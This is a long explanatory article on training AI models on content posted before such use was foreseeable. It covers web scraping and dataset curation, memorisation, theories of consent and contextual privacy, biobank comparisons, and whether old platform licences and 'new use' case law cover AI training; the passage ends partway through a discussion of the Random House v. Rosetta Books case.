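# Training AI on content posted before large-scale model training existed

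## What changed when old posts became training data?

Retroactive repurposing is the training of artificial intelligence (AI) on content that people posted before they could have expected that use. The content includes photographs, comments, blog entries, news articles and computer code. Much of it went online years before 2022, when image generators and chatbots built from such material reached the general public. People who posted in those years generally knew that strangers could see what they posted, but hardly any knew that companies would later copy billions of these items to build commercial software. Whether the permission they gave then covers the later use is now disputed in the courts and between users and the sites they post on.

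Consider a holiday photo that a woman posted publicly on a social network in the summer of 2009. It shows her on a beach with a friend, and the caption gives the friend's first name and the town. The friend has never had an account on the network or accepted its terms. The photo is still online.

### From post to model

A photo like this can reach a developer by two routes. The network may train a model on it directly; according to the U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training*, some developers use material from their own customers and users. An outsider may also get it by scraping, the automatic copying of web pages in bulk. The programs that do this, called crawlers, can reach almost anything that isn't behind a login, Scientific American reported. That includes blogs and personal web pages but not profiles set to private.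 Many developers instead start from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away.

Raw web pages make poor training material, so developers filter them. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a language model whose developers started with 104 Common Crawl releases, the last from the end of 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents in total. They removed spam and repetitive pages, then duplicates. When a page had several near-identical copies, they kept the one with the latest crawl date, which can be many years after someone wrote the text. Developers also remove "next" buttons and like counts from the remaining pages. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that this cleaning sometimes removes the name of the author or copyright owner too.

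Image datasets take a few more steps to build. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps for CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its curators took Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and extracted each image's web address and the short description that websites attach for blind readers. They downloaded the images, filtered out explicit ones, ran a program that located faces so that users of the dataset could blur them, and removed duplicates. Hong and colleagues estimate that the face detector missed at least 100 million images of real faces.

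The curators released a table of web addresses and captions. Anyone who wants the pictures has to download them again from the original sites. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* that the extraction ignores the page on which an image appeared. If the holiday photo were in such a table, its row could hold the friend's name and the town without showing that the picture came from somebody's holiday album.

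Training turns the dataset into a model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The weights start out random. For a language model, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. The software compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. The Copyright Office used the example of a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". One adjustment slightly raises the probability that the model gives to "people" after "There are few". The software repeats this process for every token in the dataset.

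Many image generators learn by a related method. The software adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict the noise, using the caption as a guide, so that it can remove it. After enough training, the model can start from pure noise and a caption and produce a new picture. Training on the holiday photo would slightly change a great many of the numbers in the model.

Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguished memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a passage when its weights store that passage in some form; extraction happens when the model reproduces the passage in its output. In a common test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained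 beam search* (2026), researchers take 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50 (about 37 words) and see whether it continues with the other 50. Cooper treats much shorter matches as weak evidence, because a common phrase can appear by chance or come from the prompt. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), even a successful match proves little unless researchers also check how readily the model produces comparable text that it never trained on.

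Some models can reproduce parts of their training data, which is hard to reconcile with AI companies' general claim to the Copyright Office that their models contain no copy of it. Cooper and co-authors got Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to reproduce the entire first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Hong and colleagues cited work in which researchers typed captions from the training data into image generators and got back pictures almost identical to the originals. But models memorise only part of what they train on, and they are more likely to memorise a bestseller with many copies online than a caption that appeared once. The owner of an ordinary old post usually cannot tell whether a model contains any of it, and removing it is a separate technical problem.

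### From photo albums to commercial models

People were already copying the public web in bulk when the holiday photo went up, though not to train chatbots or image generators. Flickr and Facebook opened in 2004, YouTube in 2005 and Twitter in 2006, and Common Crawl followed soon after. According to its own history, it dates from 2007 and began collecting pages in 2008, a year before the photo. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, wanted to give researchers web-scale data that only companies with their own crawlers had. By 2013, firms such as TinEye were building products on the data.

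During the 2010s, computer vision researchers turned to scraping photos from the web. Older face collections, such as FERET and JAFFE, came from projects whose university ethics committees required informed consent from the people pictured, as *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) recounts. Scraped collections were far larger, and some held hundreds of thousands of images of people who had posted their pictures on sites like Flickr and were unaware of this use. Critics faulted several of the best-known image datasets, including ImageNet, CelebA and COCO, over consent, according to *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2023). The company Clearview AI then gathered billions of photos from social media and other sites to build a face recognition tool for police. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) treats this as an early example of a use that people never expected.

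In 2019 Google built a text dataset called C4 from a single Common Crawl snapshot and used it to train its T5 language models. A year later OpenAI trained GPT-3, taking more than 80 percent of the tokens from filtered Common Crawl data. LAION-5B, a table of about five billion image addresses and captions from the same archive, came out in 2022. The companies behind Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen trained them on parts of it. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Mozilla Foundation later reviewed 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 64 percent used filtered Common Crawl data for training.

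The collecting continues. Common Crawl's August 2026 release holds 2.14 billion pages, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) used Common Crawl data up to October 2025. A new crawl also picks up old pages that are still online, so a dataset from 2026 can contain a lot of writing from 2009.

No single date separates posts whose writers could have expected AI training from posts whose writers could not. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* puts the line for language models at 2022. A machine learning researcher could have expected it in 2020, when the GPT-3 paper came out, but most people who wrote product reviews could not. Training on a post from 2009 is clearly retroactive and training on one from 2025 is not, but for a post from 2021 it depends on who wrote it.

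### Three meanings of consent

In 2024 more than 130,000 Instagram users reshared a notice refusing to let Meta, Instagram's owner, train AI on their pictures, including "all future AND past posts". Popular Science's *Angry Instagram posts won’t stop Meta AI from using your content* explained that the notice had no legal effect because these users had already licensed their pictures to the company when they signed up. Meta's spokesperson replied that the training was consistent with its terms and privacy policy. The company was treating acceptance of its terms as consent, while the users meant permission for AI training specifically.

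Meta relied in part on the platform licence, the permission to use posted content that users grant by accepting the terms of service. The licence is a contract between the network and the account holder, and it deals with the account holder's rights in a posted picture. How broadly its wording applies is a separate question.

A separate question under privacy law is whether a company has a legal ground for using personal data, which means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A company may have a licence to use posts but lack such a ground. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires one even when the information is already public. Consent is one possible ground. Another is legitimate interest, which allows a use without consent if the need for it outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Privacy International,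 a campaign group, considers legitimate interest the only ground that could apply to training language models, and doubts that indiscriminate scraping can meet it.

The Instagram users were talking about social expectations, meaning who they thought would look at their pictures and why. In the best-known version of this idea, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting where people shared it, so spreading even public information can violate privacy. The woman who posted the holiday photo expected her friends, and perhaps a curious stranger, to see it. She may also have counted on what legal scholars call practical obscurity, the protection her photo had as one of millions that nobody had gathered together. Scraping removes that protection, even from pictures that were always public.

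Developers often describe their sources as "publicly available". The U.S. Copyright Office cautioned that the phrase may mean only that something is on the internet, not that it is authorised. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured how websites had begun to restrict crawlers, but declined to say whether a site that had previously set no restrictions had thereby agreed to anything.

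### Who is involved

The holiday photo involves at least four parties. The poster accepted the network's terms, but the friend in the picture did not agree to anything and may not know it exists. Hong and colleagues point out that people in images may not have known of the upload or agreed to it. The network holds a licence from the poster and decides who can see the page. An outside developer who scraped the picture has no agreement with any of them, unless the network's terms for visitors count as one. If a passing stranger took the photo, that person is a fifth party, because the photographer is usually the first owner of the copyright.

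The poster might be happy to see her photo in a training set while the friend objects, and her agreement does not settle the matter for him. The parties can also lose track of each other. Hong and colleagues found a military document showing a person's social security number, which had been posted to a social media account in that person's name. The copy in CommonPool came from an unrelated image-hosting site, and deleting the original post would not have removed the copy on that site.

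### Why old posts are a different case

Someone who uploads a beach photo today can take AI training into account when deciding whether to post it, limit it to friends, or crop somebody out. Someone who posted one in 2009 had no reason to consider AI training, and it is too late to make that decision now. Tyler King, a student writing on Fordham University's privacy blog in 2024, argued that when Meta said it would use posts going back to 2007, users could no longer withhold them in protest because they had already made them. Wong, in *Exploitation of User Generated Content For Generative Ai*, objects that platforms force people to choose between accepting AI training and leaving. Even leaving may achieve little for old posts. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) imagines a start-up that asks several platforms for pictures their users uploaded in the past, and some of the people affected may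 have deleted their accounts by then.

Hong and colleagues concluded that informed consent is "retroactively implausible" for content posted years before large models existed. In their audit of a sample of CommonPool, they confirmed that 168 images of CVs belonged to people with a public presence online. They found an early date for 70 of these images, and most of those 70 were online before 2022.

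The difference has limits. A person who heard about AI training in 2023 and left her old albums public made a choice of a kind, and a network that gives notice before it starts training leaves users time to delete things. But notice helps only people who hear about it and can still get into their accounts, and deleting a post doesn't remove copies already in an archive. Common Crawl, for example, does not alter its raw files once it has written them. Reposting makes the difference less clear still. When sharing pictures from 2016 became a trend on social media, as CTV News' *Viral 2016 social media trend a gold mine for AI firms* reported, people made a new decision about old photos, although many of them had no idea how useful dated pictures are to AI firms. The year of posting matters less for the friend on the beach, because he never decided to upload the photo.

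Rules about training usually take one of two forms. Under an opt-in rule, a developer may use content only if the person first agrees. Under an opt-out rule, the developer may use it unless the person refuses. The rules differ in what happens when someone doesn't respond, which is the usual case with old content. The woman who posted the holiday photo may have lost her password, forgotten the album or died. Without a response from her, the picture stays out of the dataset under opt-in but can be included under opt-out. When she uploads something new, the network can at least ask her then. The friend has no account where he could change a setting, and under either rule someone would first have to identify him.

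## Can people have consented to a use nobody had foreseen?

A court may decide whether training on the holiday photo was lawful without settling the ethical question of whether the woman who posted it agreed. Ethicists have studied consent longest in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that one person consents to another person's act under a certain description of that act. In 2009 the woman agreed that a social network would show her picture to people. Nobody could have described the act to her as "training a commercial image generator", because no such product existed. She could have agreed to training only if consent to showing a picture also covers training on it, or if she knowingly left later uses open.

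### The photo and the usual conditions

Ethicists generally consider consent valid when it is voluntary, informed and given by someone able to decide. Research codes also let people withdraw it, and the GDPR further requires it to be specific.

Voluntariness is the least problematic condition of consent here. Philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees, and nobody threatened the woman. Users of a dominant network may have less choice than they seem to. In 2019 Germany's competition authority ruled that Facebook had abused its market power by making people accept data collection from other websites and apps as a condition of using the service. But she could still choose whether to upload this picture.

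Nobody hid anything from the woman, since the network didn't know what was coming either. Ethicists usually accept that a volunteer in an early drug trial can give informed consent even though the side effects are still unknown. Bromwich and Millum (2013) go further and argue that consent can be valid when the person giving it does not understand everything the researcher ought to disclose. On this reasoning, ignorance of the future doesn't invalidate consent. But the volunteer is ignorant only of the risks, since she knows that she is taking an experimental drug and that it may have unknown effects. The woman was ignorant of the act itself, because she had no idea that she was contributing to anything except a photo album.

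Consent can't specify every detail. A surgeon, for example, can't describe every movement of the scalpel in advance. But bioethicists usually disapprove of a patient agreeing to whatever the doctor thinks appropriate. Consent to display a photo plausibly covers resizing it or moving it to a new server. Training an AI on the photo is a different activity that mostly benefits other people, and no ordinary reading of "show this to people" includes it.

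The right to withdraw has been part of research ethics since the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The woman can delete her photo, but that doesn't remove copies in archives or undo any training. The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Taipei*, a code for health databases and biobanks, lets people withdraw identifiable data at any time, but only from future use. To withdraw her photo, the woman would first have to find out that a developer had it. The developer could then meet that standard by leaving the photo out of the next model, even if the current one had already been trained on it.

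Silence can express consent where a convention gives it that meaning, as when a patient watches a nurse approach with a syringe and doesn't protest. No such convention exists for old albums, so she didn't consent by leaving hers public after 2022. Developers also can't assume that she would have agreed if someone had asked. Doctors assume this about unconscious patients because most people would want the treatment, but developers have no similar reason. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports a survey in which 90 percent of the public opposed training on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Some of them might still agree if asked, but nobody can presume that they would.

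None of these conditions comes into play for the friend in the picture, who agreed to nothing.

### Three problems particular to AI

Giada Pistilli and Bruna Trevelin, of the AI company Hugging Face, argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that AI creates three problems for consent that medicine does not: a scope problem, a temporality problem and an autonomy trap.

The scope problem begins with people who can neither agree nor refuse because they don't know that anyone has scraped their data. Pistilli and Trevelin add that even someone who knows cannot foresee what a generative model will produce. In their example, a voice actor records samples for audiobooks, and the actor's synthetic voice could later endorse a politician or deliver hate speech. But this second point also applies to a person who uploads a photo today, fully aware of AI training, because she can't foresee the outputs either. If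 consent required that much foresight, nobody could ever consent to AI training, and few patients could consent to an experimental drug. Old posts are different because the people who wrote them did not know about AI training.

The temporality problem concerns what happens after consent. Personal data still influences a model after training, developers modify the model, and its outputs may end up in the training data of later models. Each step weakens the link to the original permission, which Pistilli and Trevelin call "consent decay". They also point out that a later company may not have the original dataset, so it couldn't ask people again. The idea fits a permission that suited the first use and later became outdated. The holiday photo is a harder case, because the permission was already more than a decade old when image generators reached the public.

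Pistilli and Trevelin use the term "autonomy trap" to mean that people who agree to the use of their data may help build systems that later narrow their own choices. Their examples include borrowers whose financial histories go into the algorithms that decide who gets a loan. The argument is weak for a single photo. Refusing would not have protected the woman, because a lender's model would judge her the same way whether or not its developers had trained on her picture. The trap is a reason to regulate what companies build with pooled data, but asking each contributor for consent would do little to prevent it.

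Pistilli and Trevelin close with a suggestion from Catherine Flick, who wrote a dissertation on consent in information technology. Flick treats consent as waiving an expectation that other people would normally have to respect. By posting her photo in public, the woman waived the expectation that strangers would not look at it. Whether she waived any expectation about bulk copying depends on what people in her position were entitled to expect.

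### The norms of the setting

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy is about those expectations. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that every social setting has its own norms about what information people may gather there and to whom they may pass it, and that breaking these norms violates privacy. A doctor, for example, may describe a patient's illness to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Nissenbaum developed the theory partly to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places.

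Judging a flow of information requires knowing who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. In 2009 the woman sent a picture of herself and a friend to people she knew, and perhaps a few strangers, so that they could look at it. When a developer she has never heard of scrapes the picture along with billions of others, possibly no person ever looks at it. The people in the picture are the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed.

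This approach can explain much that consent cannot. It protects the friend, because the norms about holiday photos apply to him whether or not he has an account. It also explains why *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) distinguishes text that anyone can reach from text that its writer intended for the public. And it doesn't depend on people reading notices. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argued that clearer privacy policies would not fix notice and consent, because nobody can grasp all the relevant facts when they click. Nissenbaum wanted rules about what websites may collect and share in each setting. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* calls the theory perhaps the dominant one among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science, although US state privacy laws still rest largely on notice and choice.

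The theory works less well for new technology, because norms form slowly and in 2009 people had none about AI training. If every departure from established norms were wrong, the first search engines would have been wrong too, yet many people who post in public now want search engines to find them. So a mismatch with the old norms is a reason for suspicion, which a developer might answer by showing that the new use does enough good. The mismatch is also smaller for a programmer who put code online for anyone to study than for a member of a bereavement forum, so the programmer has less reason to complain.

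### What biobanks do differently

Biobanks are the closest precedent for agreeing to unknown uses. They store blood, tissue and health records for decades, and when people donate, nobody knows which studies will use the material. UK Biobank set out to recruit 500,000 people, and asking that many donors about every study would be slow, so many biobanks ask once. Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025), in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, describe this "broad consent" as a single agreement to future, unspecified research. The US rules for federally supported research have allowed it since 2018.

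Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019) argue in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* that people can consent to unspecified research, because they delegate choices all the time. They may ask a friend to order for them in a restaurant, and a couple who marry commit to a future neither can predict. A person who delegates doesn't need to know every later decision, but should know how the other party will decide and with what aims. Sheehan and colleagues conclude that broad consent respects people's autonomy as long as they understand what kind of consent they are giving.

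People can consent to a use nobody has foreseen if they know they are leaving the use open. Biobank donors know this because they donate to support open-ended research. Someone who joined a social network to share photos with friends had no such purpose in mind, whatever the terms of service said.

Even when donors are informed, ethicists accept broad consent only with safeguards. The samples must be used within a known field. *Ethics and biobanks* explains that donors agree to biomedical research, not to police work, paternity investigations or immigration control. *Participatory Disease Surveillance Systems* adds that an ethics committee or similar body must approve every new study and that donors must be able to withdraw at any time. Some biobanks also limit what researchers can see. UK Biobank, for example, collects only coded data about health conditions and stores names and addresses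 separately, in encrypted form.

Social networks offer little of this for AI training. A model trained on holiday photos isn't limited to an agreed field, since customers may use it for advertising, entertainment or almost anything else. The company that profits from a new use also decides whether to go ahead. A privacy regulator may object, but researchers at a biobank need a committee's approval before they start. Some networks offer a form of withdrawal, but an outside developer who scrapes the web usually has no relationship with the people whose content it collects.

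Broad consent has critics even in biobanks. Rothstein and colleagues describe a healthy 25-year-old who gives a biobank unlimited access to future health records. Years later, when the donor has long forgotten the form, those records mention mental illness or domestic violence. Rothstein and colleagues would limit access to future records to a fixed period, such as five years, and have biobanks ask again. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* raises a related concern about European consents that run for up to 30 years, during which laws and research values can change radically. If open-ended consent becomes outdated even for people who chose it under an ethics committee's oversight, it is hard to see how consent given with a click in 2009 could have remained more valid.

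Medical rules are looser in some cases, however. US researchers may remove the identifying details from samples and health records and then use them without telling the patients. A developer could fairly ask why old posts deserve more protection than stored medical samples and records. The best answer is that the developer usually hasn't removed the identifying details. The holiday photo shows two faces, and the caption gives a name and a town.

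### The case for using old posts

Defenders of training on old posts can concede that nobody foresaw it and argue that publishing something leaves it open to uses the writer didn't expect. A woman who posted a restaurant review in 2009 could not have predicted that a rival restaurant's owner would use it to improve his menu, or that a linguist would count its adjectives, and neither of them had to ask her. Nobody could write in public if every unexpected use needed permission. This view goes back at least to 1890, when the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who shaped the country's privacy law, held that the right to privacy ends when a person publishes the facts or consents to their publication.

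The argument works well for reviews, essays and other writing addressed to the world, but badly for the friend on the beach, who published nothing. It also does not cover things that people put online by mistake. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, cites a count of about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in a single Common Crawl archive. People in 2009 did accept unknown readers, but those readers were mostly individuals reading one page at a time, and accepting them is a smaller concession than accepting a company that copies everything.

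There is a good argument that the licence the woman gave the network covers unforeseen changes that serve the purpose of the original agreement. General wording is meant to cover what nobody can list in advance. Networks have changed a great deal since 2009, and they could hardly have asked millions of users for fresh permission each time they adopted a new file format or redesigned the page. The argument gets weaker as the new use moves away from the original purpose. Someone who lets a friend order her dinner accepts that she may get a dish she has never heard of, but she hasn't agreed to let him buy a coat with her card.

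Another defence rests on the difference between learning from something and republishing it. Training on the beach photo changes the model's parameters very slightly, and usually doesn't lead to anyone seeing the photo again. The model gains a little general information about light, sand and how people stand. Art students learn from other people's pictures in much the same way. If nobody is worse off, the defender may ask what the woman has lost.

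For most ordinary posts, the answer is probably very little. The argument fails where a model reproduces what it trained on. It also covers only one post at a time, while developers take billions. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* notes that models partly compete with the authors whose work went into them. A student may also compete with the people she learned from, but she can't replace thousands of illustrators at once. AI companies don't always accept the argument when the material is theirs. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, points out that OpenAI objected when it believed that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI's data without authorisation to build a model. This inconsistency is awkward for anyone who holds that learning never needs permission, though it doesn't prove OpenAI wrong in either case, and a company with explicit terms has a different complaint from a person who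 never thought of setting any.

The most serious defence concedes that the woman did not consent but holds that the use can still be justified. People justifiably use information without consent every day, as when reporters write about politicians who would rather they didn't. Many ethicists accept that safe studies comparing two common drugs can go ahead without a full consent procedure, and traffic authorities don't ask each driver before changing the rules of the road. Solove and Hartzog (2025), in *The Great Scrape*, criticise scraping as contrary to basic privacy principles, but they also warn that ending it would damage search, research and journalism. European privacy law also recognises grounds other than consent, including legitimate interest. If a model helps a great many people and barely harms each poster, a duty to find and ask them all could prevent a large benefit for the sake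 of a formality.

This argument is right that missing consent doesn't automatically make a use wrong, but the developer still has to show that the use is acceptable without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for robust consent tends to grow with the risk and controversy of an act, and when the person who wants to act has a conflict of interest and little supervision. Training on a holiday photo usually carries little risk for the people in it, but the use is controversial, and the company doing the training stands to profit and mostly supervises itself. Solove and Hartzog would have the law put the public interest at the centre, so a medical research model might be allowed where a tool for identifying strangers would not. A company that relies on this argument also has to give up the claim that its users agreed.

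### Asking a sample of the public

If individuals cannot be found or did not understand the question, perhaps a group could answer for them. Lin Kyi, Paul Gölz, Robin Berjon and Asia Biega proposed this in *From Clicks to Consensus*, presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. Their "consent assembly" is modelled on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a public question and make recommendations. Ireland has used such bodies to consider same-sex marriage and abortion.

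The process would start when a regulator or a company asks for a decision about a use of data. Organisers of citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then draw 30 to 200 members by lottery from those who volunteer, so that the group resembles the population. A consent assembly might also balance people who care a lot about privacy with people who don't. Members would hear from the companies and from independent experts, and then debate. They could accept the use, reject it or attach conditions, such as a limit on how long a company may keep the data. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75 percent of members support, and calling a new assembly when the technology or the law changes.

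One of their two worked examples is the start-up from the first section, which offers to pay platforms for old pictures. The platforms plan to hand over only pictures from users who once agreed to "sharing data with third parties", but they doubt that this agreement covers generative AI, so they request an assembly. The national privacy regulator recruits both people who uploaded photos and people who never did, which gives someone like the friend a voice. It also runs a separate assembly for women and racialised people, because of how earlier AI systems affected them. In the example, the members refuse, reasoning that the earlier consent was not valid for this purpose because users could not have known that such a technology would exist.

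Kyi and colleagues invented this refusal using speculative design, a method in which researchers imagine a future system in detail to think about it. An outside expert on citizens' assemblies checked that the procedure was realistic, but no real assembly voted, so the refusal is not evidence of what real people would decide. In the other example, about data for improving websites, the imaginary members agree but set conditions. A real assembly on old photos might do the same, perhaps by asking for payment or excluding pictures of children.

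The most obvious objection to an assembly is that it overrides people who disagree. With a threshold of 75 percent, up to a quarter of the members could oppose a decision that then applies to everyone. A refusal would also bind a blogger who would be delighted to see her work in a model. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* reports a similar complaint in medicine, where some ethicists call it paternalistic to forbid people from giving broad consent if they find it acceptable. Kyi and colleagues admit that their proposal reduces individual choice, and they would let people opt out of the collective decision. That helps those who hear about the opt-out, but it again raises the problem of people who can't use it because they have lost their passwords or died.

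It is also doubtful that the result is consent. A hundred members may understand image generators well after several weekends of study, but that doesn't inform the millions of people who didn't take part. Their decision is more like that of a parliament or an ethics committee. Kyi and colleagues themselves think assemblies might fit the GDPR better if they set default choices that individuals could change. The idea looks stronger on that more modest reading, because outsiders would examine a new use before it begins, as they do for biobanks but not for social networks.

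Assemblies also face considerable practical objections. They take time, and companies with money at stake would try to influence them, as they already influence the design of consent notices. Kyi and colleagues would therefore have a neutral body, such as a regulator or a privacy group, organise them. Even then, a national assembly could direct only the companies within its country's jurisdiction, while a scraped copy of the holiday photo may be stored in an archive on another continent.

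## Did the terms people accepted license AI training?

A platform licence can permit uses that neither side had in mind when they agreed to it, and American courts interpret licences mainly by their wording. According to Popular Science, Instagram's licence lets Meta copy, modify and make derivative works from whatever users upload, and these rights now cover AI training. Other platforms had narrower licences, and even the broad ones had limits.

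### What the licences allowed

Facebook's early terms were broad. *Facebook Copyright Policy* (Gelman, 2006) quotes a version that gave the company an "irrevocable, perpetual" licence to copy, reformat, translate and distribute everything members posted. Facebook could also "prepare derivative works of, or incorporate into other works" the same material. A training dataset is arguably one of those other works, so that phrase would be a good starting point for Facebook's legal defence.

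Facebook's *Statement of Rights and Responsibilities*, dated 21 December 2009, gave the company a worldwide, royalty-free licence to "use" photos and videos. It defined "use" as to "use, copy, publicly perform or display, distribute, modify, translate, and create derivative works". Training involves copying, and developers modify pictures when they crop or resize them. It is much less clear whether the finished model is a derivative work of each photo. Because the definition of "use" includes the word "use", it also doesn't settle whether the licence covers uses that aren't on the list.

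The 2009 licence was subject to the user's privacy settings, so it would be hard to argue that Facebook could train a public image generator on a photo shared only with friends. The licence ended when the user deleted the photo or her account, unless she had shared the photo with others and they had kept it. A separate clause for people who built apps on Facebook let the company analyse their content and data "for any purpose, including commercial", but the ordinary user's licence had no similar clause. A user could argue from this difference that her licence did not allow analysis, and Facebook could reply that "use" already covered it. A later version of the licence added the verbs "host" and "run". *Copyright license limited for the purposes of that same service*, a summary by Agnes on a website that reviews terms of service, still classed that version as limited to the purposes of the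 service.

Twitter's licence dates from 10 September 2009 and, according to The Quint, has barely changed since. When Twitter introduced it, the company told users that their tweets belonged to them but that it could "use, copy, reproduce, process, adapt, modify, publish, transmit, display and distribute" them "because that's what we do". "Process" fits AI training better than any verb in Facebook's list, since training is a form of data processing, but in 2009 the company was describing a service that published short messages.

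In the June 2011 version of Twitter's *Terms of Service*, the licence applied "in any and all media or distribution methods (now known or later developed)". This covers new ways of getting a tweet to readers, not every future technology, and training doesn't get a tweet to anyone. A tip printed beside the clause described it as permission to make tweets "available to the rest of the world". The reasons the terms gave for modifying a tweet were transmitting it, displaying it and fitting it to different networks and devices.

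By September 2014 Twitter had added a right to "provide, promote, and improve the Services" to its *Terms of Service*, and the phrase was still there in June 2018. "Improve the Services" is probably the wording in these licences that best supports a platform's case for training AI on posts. A model that filters spam or ranks tweets plainly improves Twitter. A chatbot that answers questions inside Twitter might count too, but one that the company sells separately looks more like a new product. The same sentence of the terms lets Twitter pass tweets to other companies, but only to syndicate, broadcast, distribute, promote or publish them, and training a model is none of these. The right to improve the services was also added too late to cover a tweet from 2010, unless later terms can apply to earlier posts.

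Flickr had the narrowest licence of the three. Its owner, Yahoo, could use, modify and adapt public photos "solely for the purpose for which such Content was submitted or made available". Clarke (2010), in *Internet Users' Second-Party Exposure*, dated those terms to 24 November 2008 and noted that the licence excluded private services such as Yahoo Mail. The licence ended when the user took the photo down, according to Lifehacker Australia. Flickr explained on its blog that it needed the licence to run the site, for example to make small, medium and large versions of each photo. Someone who uploaded a beach photo in 2009 did so to store it and let people see it, and training a commercial model serves neither purpose. Flickr users could also choose a Creative Commons licence, which lets the public reuse a photo on stated conditions, but that was a separate permission and the default was "All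 Rights Reserved".

### What the poster could not license

People can license only the rights they own, so the woman could not license the holiday photo if a passing stranger took it. She also could not license a newspaper cartoon she had reposted, the pop song playing in the background of her video, or a recipe she had pasted from a cookbook. Old accounts contain a lot of material like this, and a social network often can't tell it apart from what users made themselves.

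Facebook in 2006 and Twitter in 2011 required users to guarantee that they had the right to license their posts to the platform. Facebook's 2009 terms banned posts that infringed other people's rights. If somebody sued Facebook over a user's post, the user had to cover the company's losses, including reasonable legal fees.

These promises shift the cost of a mistake to the user, but they don't give the network the stranger's permission. If he sued over training, the network would need another defence, such as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. In theory, it could then demand that the woman cover its costs. A network seems unlikely to do this to millions of its own users, so the promises probably matter more as a deterrent than as a source of money.

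The friend in the photo doesn't own a copyright in his own face. His objection is about privacy, which a copyright licence doesn't address and the woman can't waive for him. Some US states give people a right of publicity, which protects them against unauthorised commercial use of their name or likeness. Peter Yu, a law professor at Texas A&M, told Popular Science that because this right focuses on commercial use, it would probably do little for Instagram users whose pictures train a model. He thought privacy law in places such as the European Union might help more.

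### Old contracts and new technology

Courts have often had to decide whether an old licence covers a technology that arrived later. American lawyers call this the "new use" problem. Past cases have usually involved films, music and books, and their outcomes have depended heavily on each contract's wording.

The decision that helps platforms most is *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998), which FindLaw's *Second Circuit Reversal Regarding Disney’s Fantasia On Videocassettes* explains. In 1939 the composer Igor Stravinsky licensed Disney to record *The Rite of Spring* "in any manner, medium or form" for the film *Fantasia*. Disney released the film on video in 1991 and reportedly made $190 million, according to FilmSuits' *Fantasia*. Boosey & Hawkes, a music publisher that had acquired Stravinsky's copyright, sued, pointing out that the contract had no clause about future technologies.

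A federal appeals court in New York held that Disney's right to record in any medium extended to video. Judge Pierre Leval relied on *Bartsch v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer*, a 1968 decision that film rights sold in 1930 included the right to show the film on television. The judges in that case reasoned that if the words of a licence are broad enough to cover a new use, the person granting it should have negotiated an exception. Leval added that this holds at least when the new medium was not completely unknown at the time, and Disney had shown that a small market for watching films at home existed by 1939. However, the court sent a dispute over a contract condition about performing the music in licensed theatres back for trial, and it revived Boosey's copyright claims under the laws of at least 18 other countries.

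Facebook could argue that "use" and "modify" are as broad as "any manner, medium or form", and that a user who disliked them should have asked for an exception. But it makes little sense to put that burden on users who accepted the terms by ticking a box and, unlike Stravinsky with Disney, had no chance to negotiate. Courts also tend to read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them.

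The timing is also worse for the platforms. Witnesses in *Bartsch* testified that engineers had demonstrated television in New York as early as 1927, three years before the contract. Researchers were already training software on photographs in 2009, but there was not even a small market for image generators. Someone who watches *Fantasia* on video still hears *The Rite of Spring* as part of the film, while people who use a model trained on the holiday photo usually never see the photo.

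Three years after *Boosey*, a lower court, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, applied the same principles in *Random House, Inc. v. Rosetta Books LLC* (2001), and the licensee, Random House, lost. Its contracts with the novelists William Styron, Kurt Vonnegut and Robert B. Parker, dating from between 1961 and 1982, gave it the right to "print, publish and sell the work in book form". In February 2001 a new company, Rosetta Books, began selling eight of their books as e-books under new agreements with the authors. Random House sued the next day, but the court refused to stop the sales.

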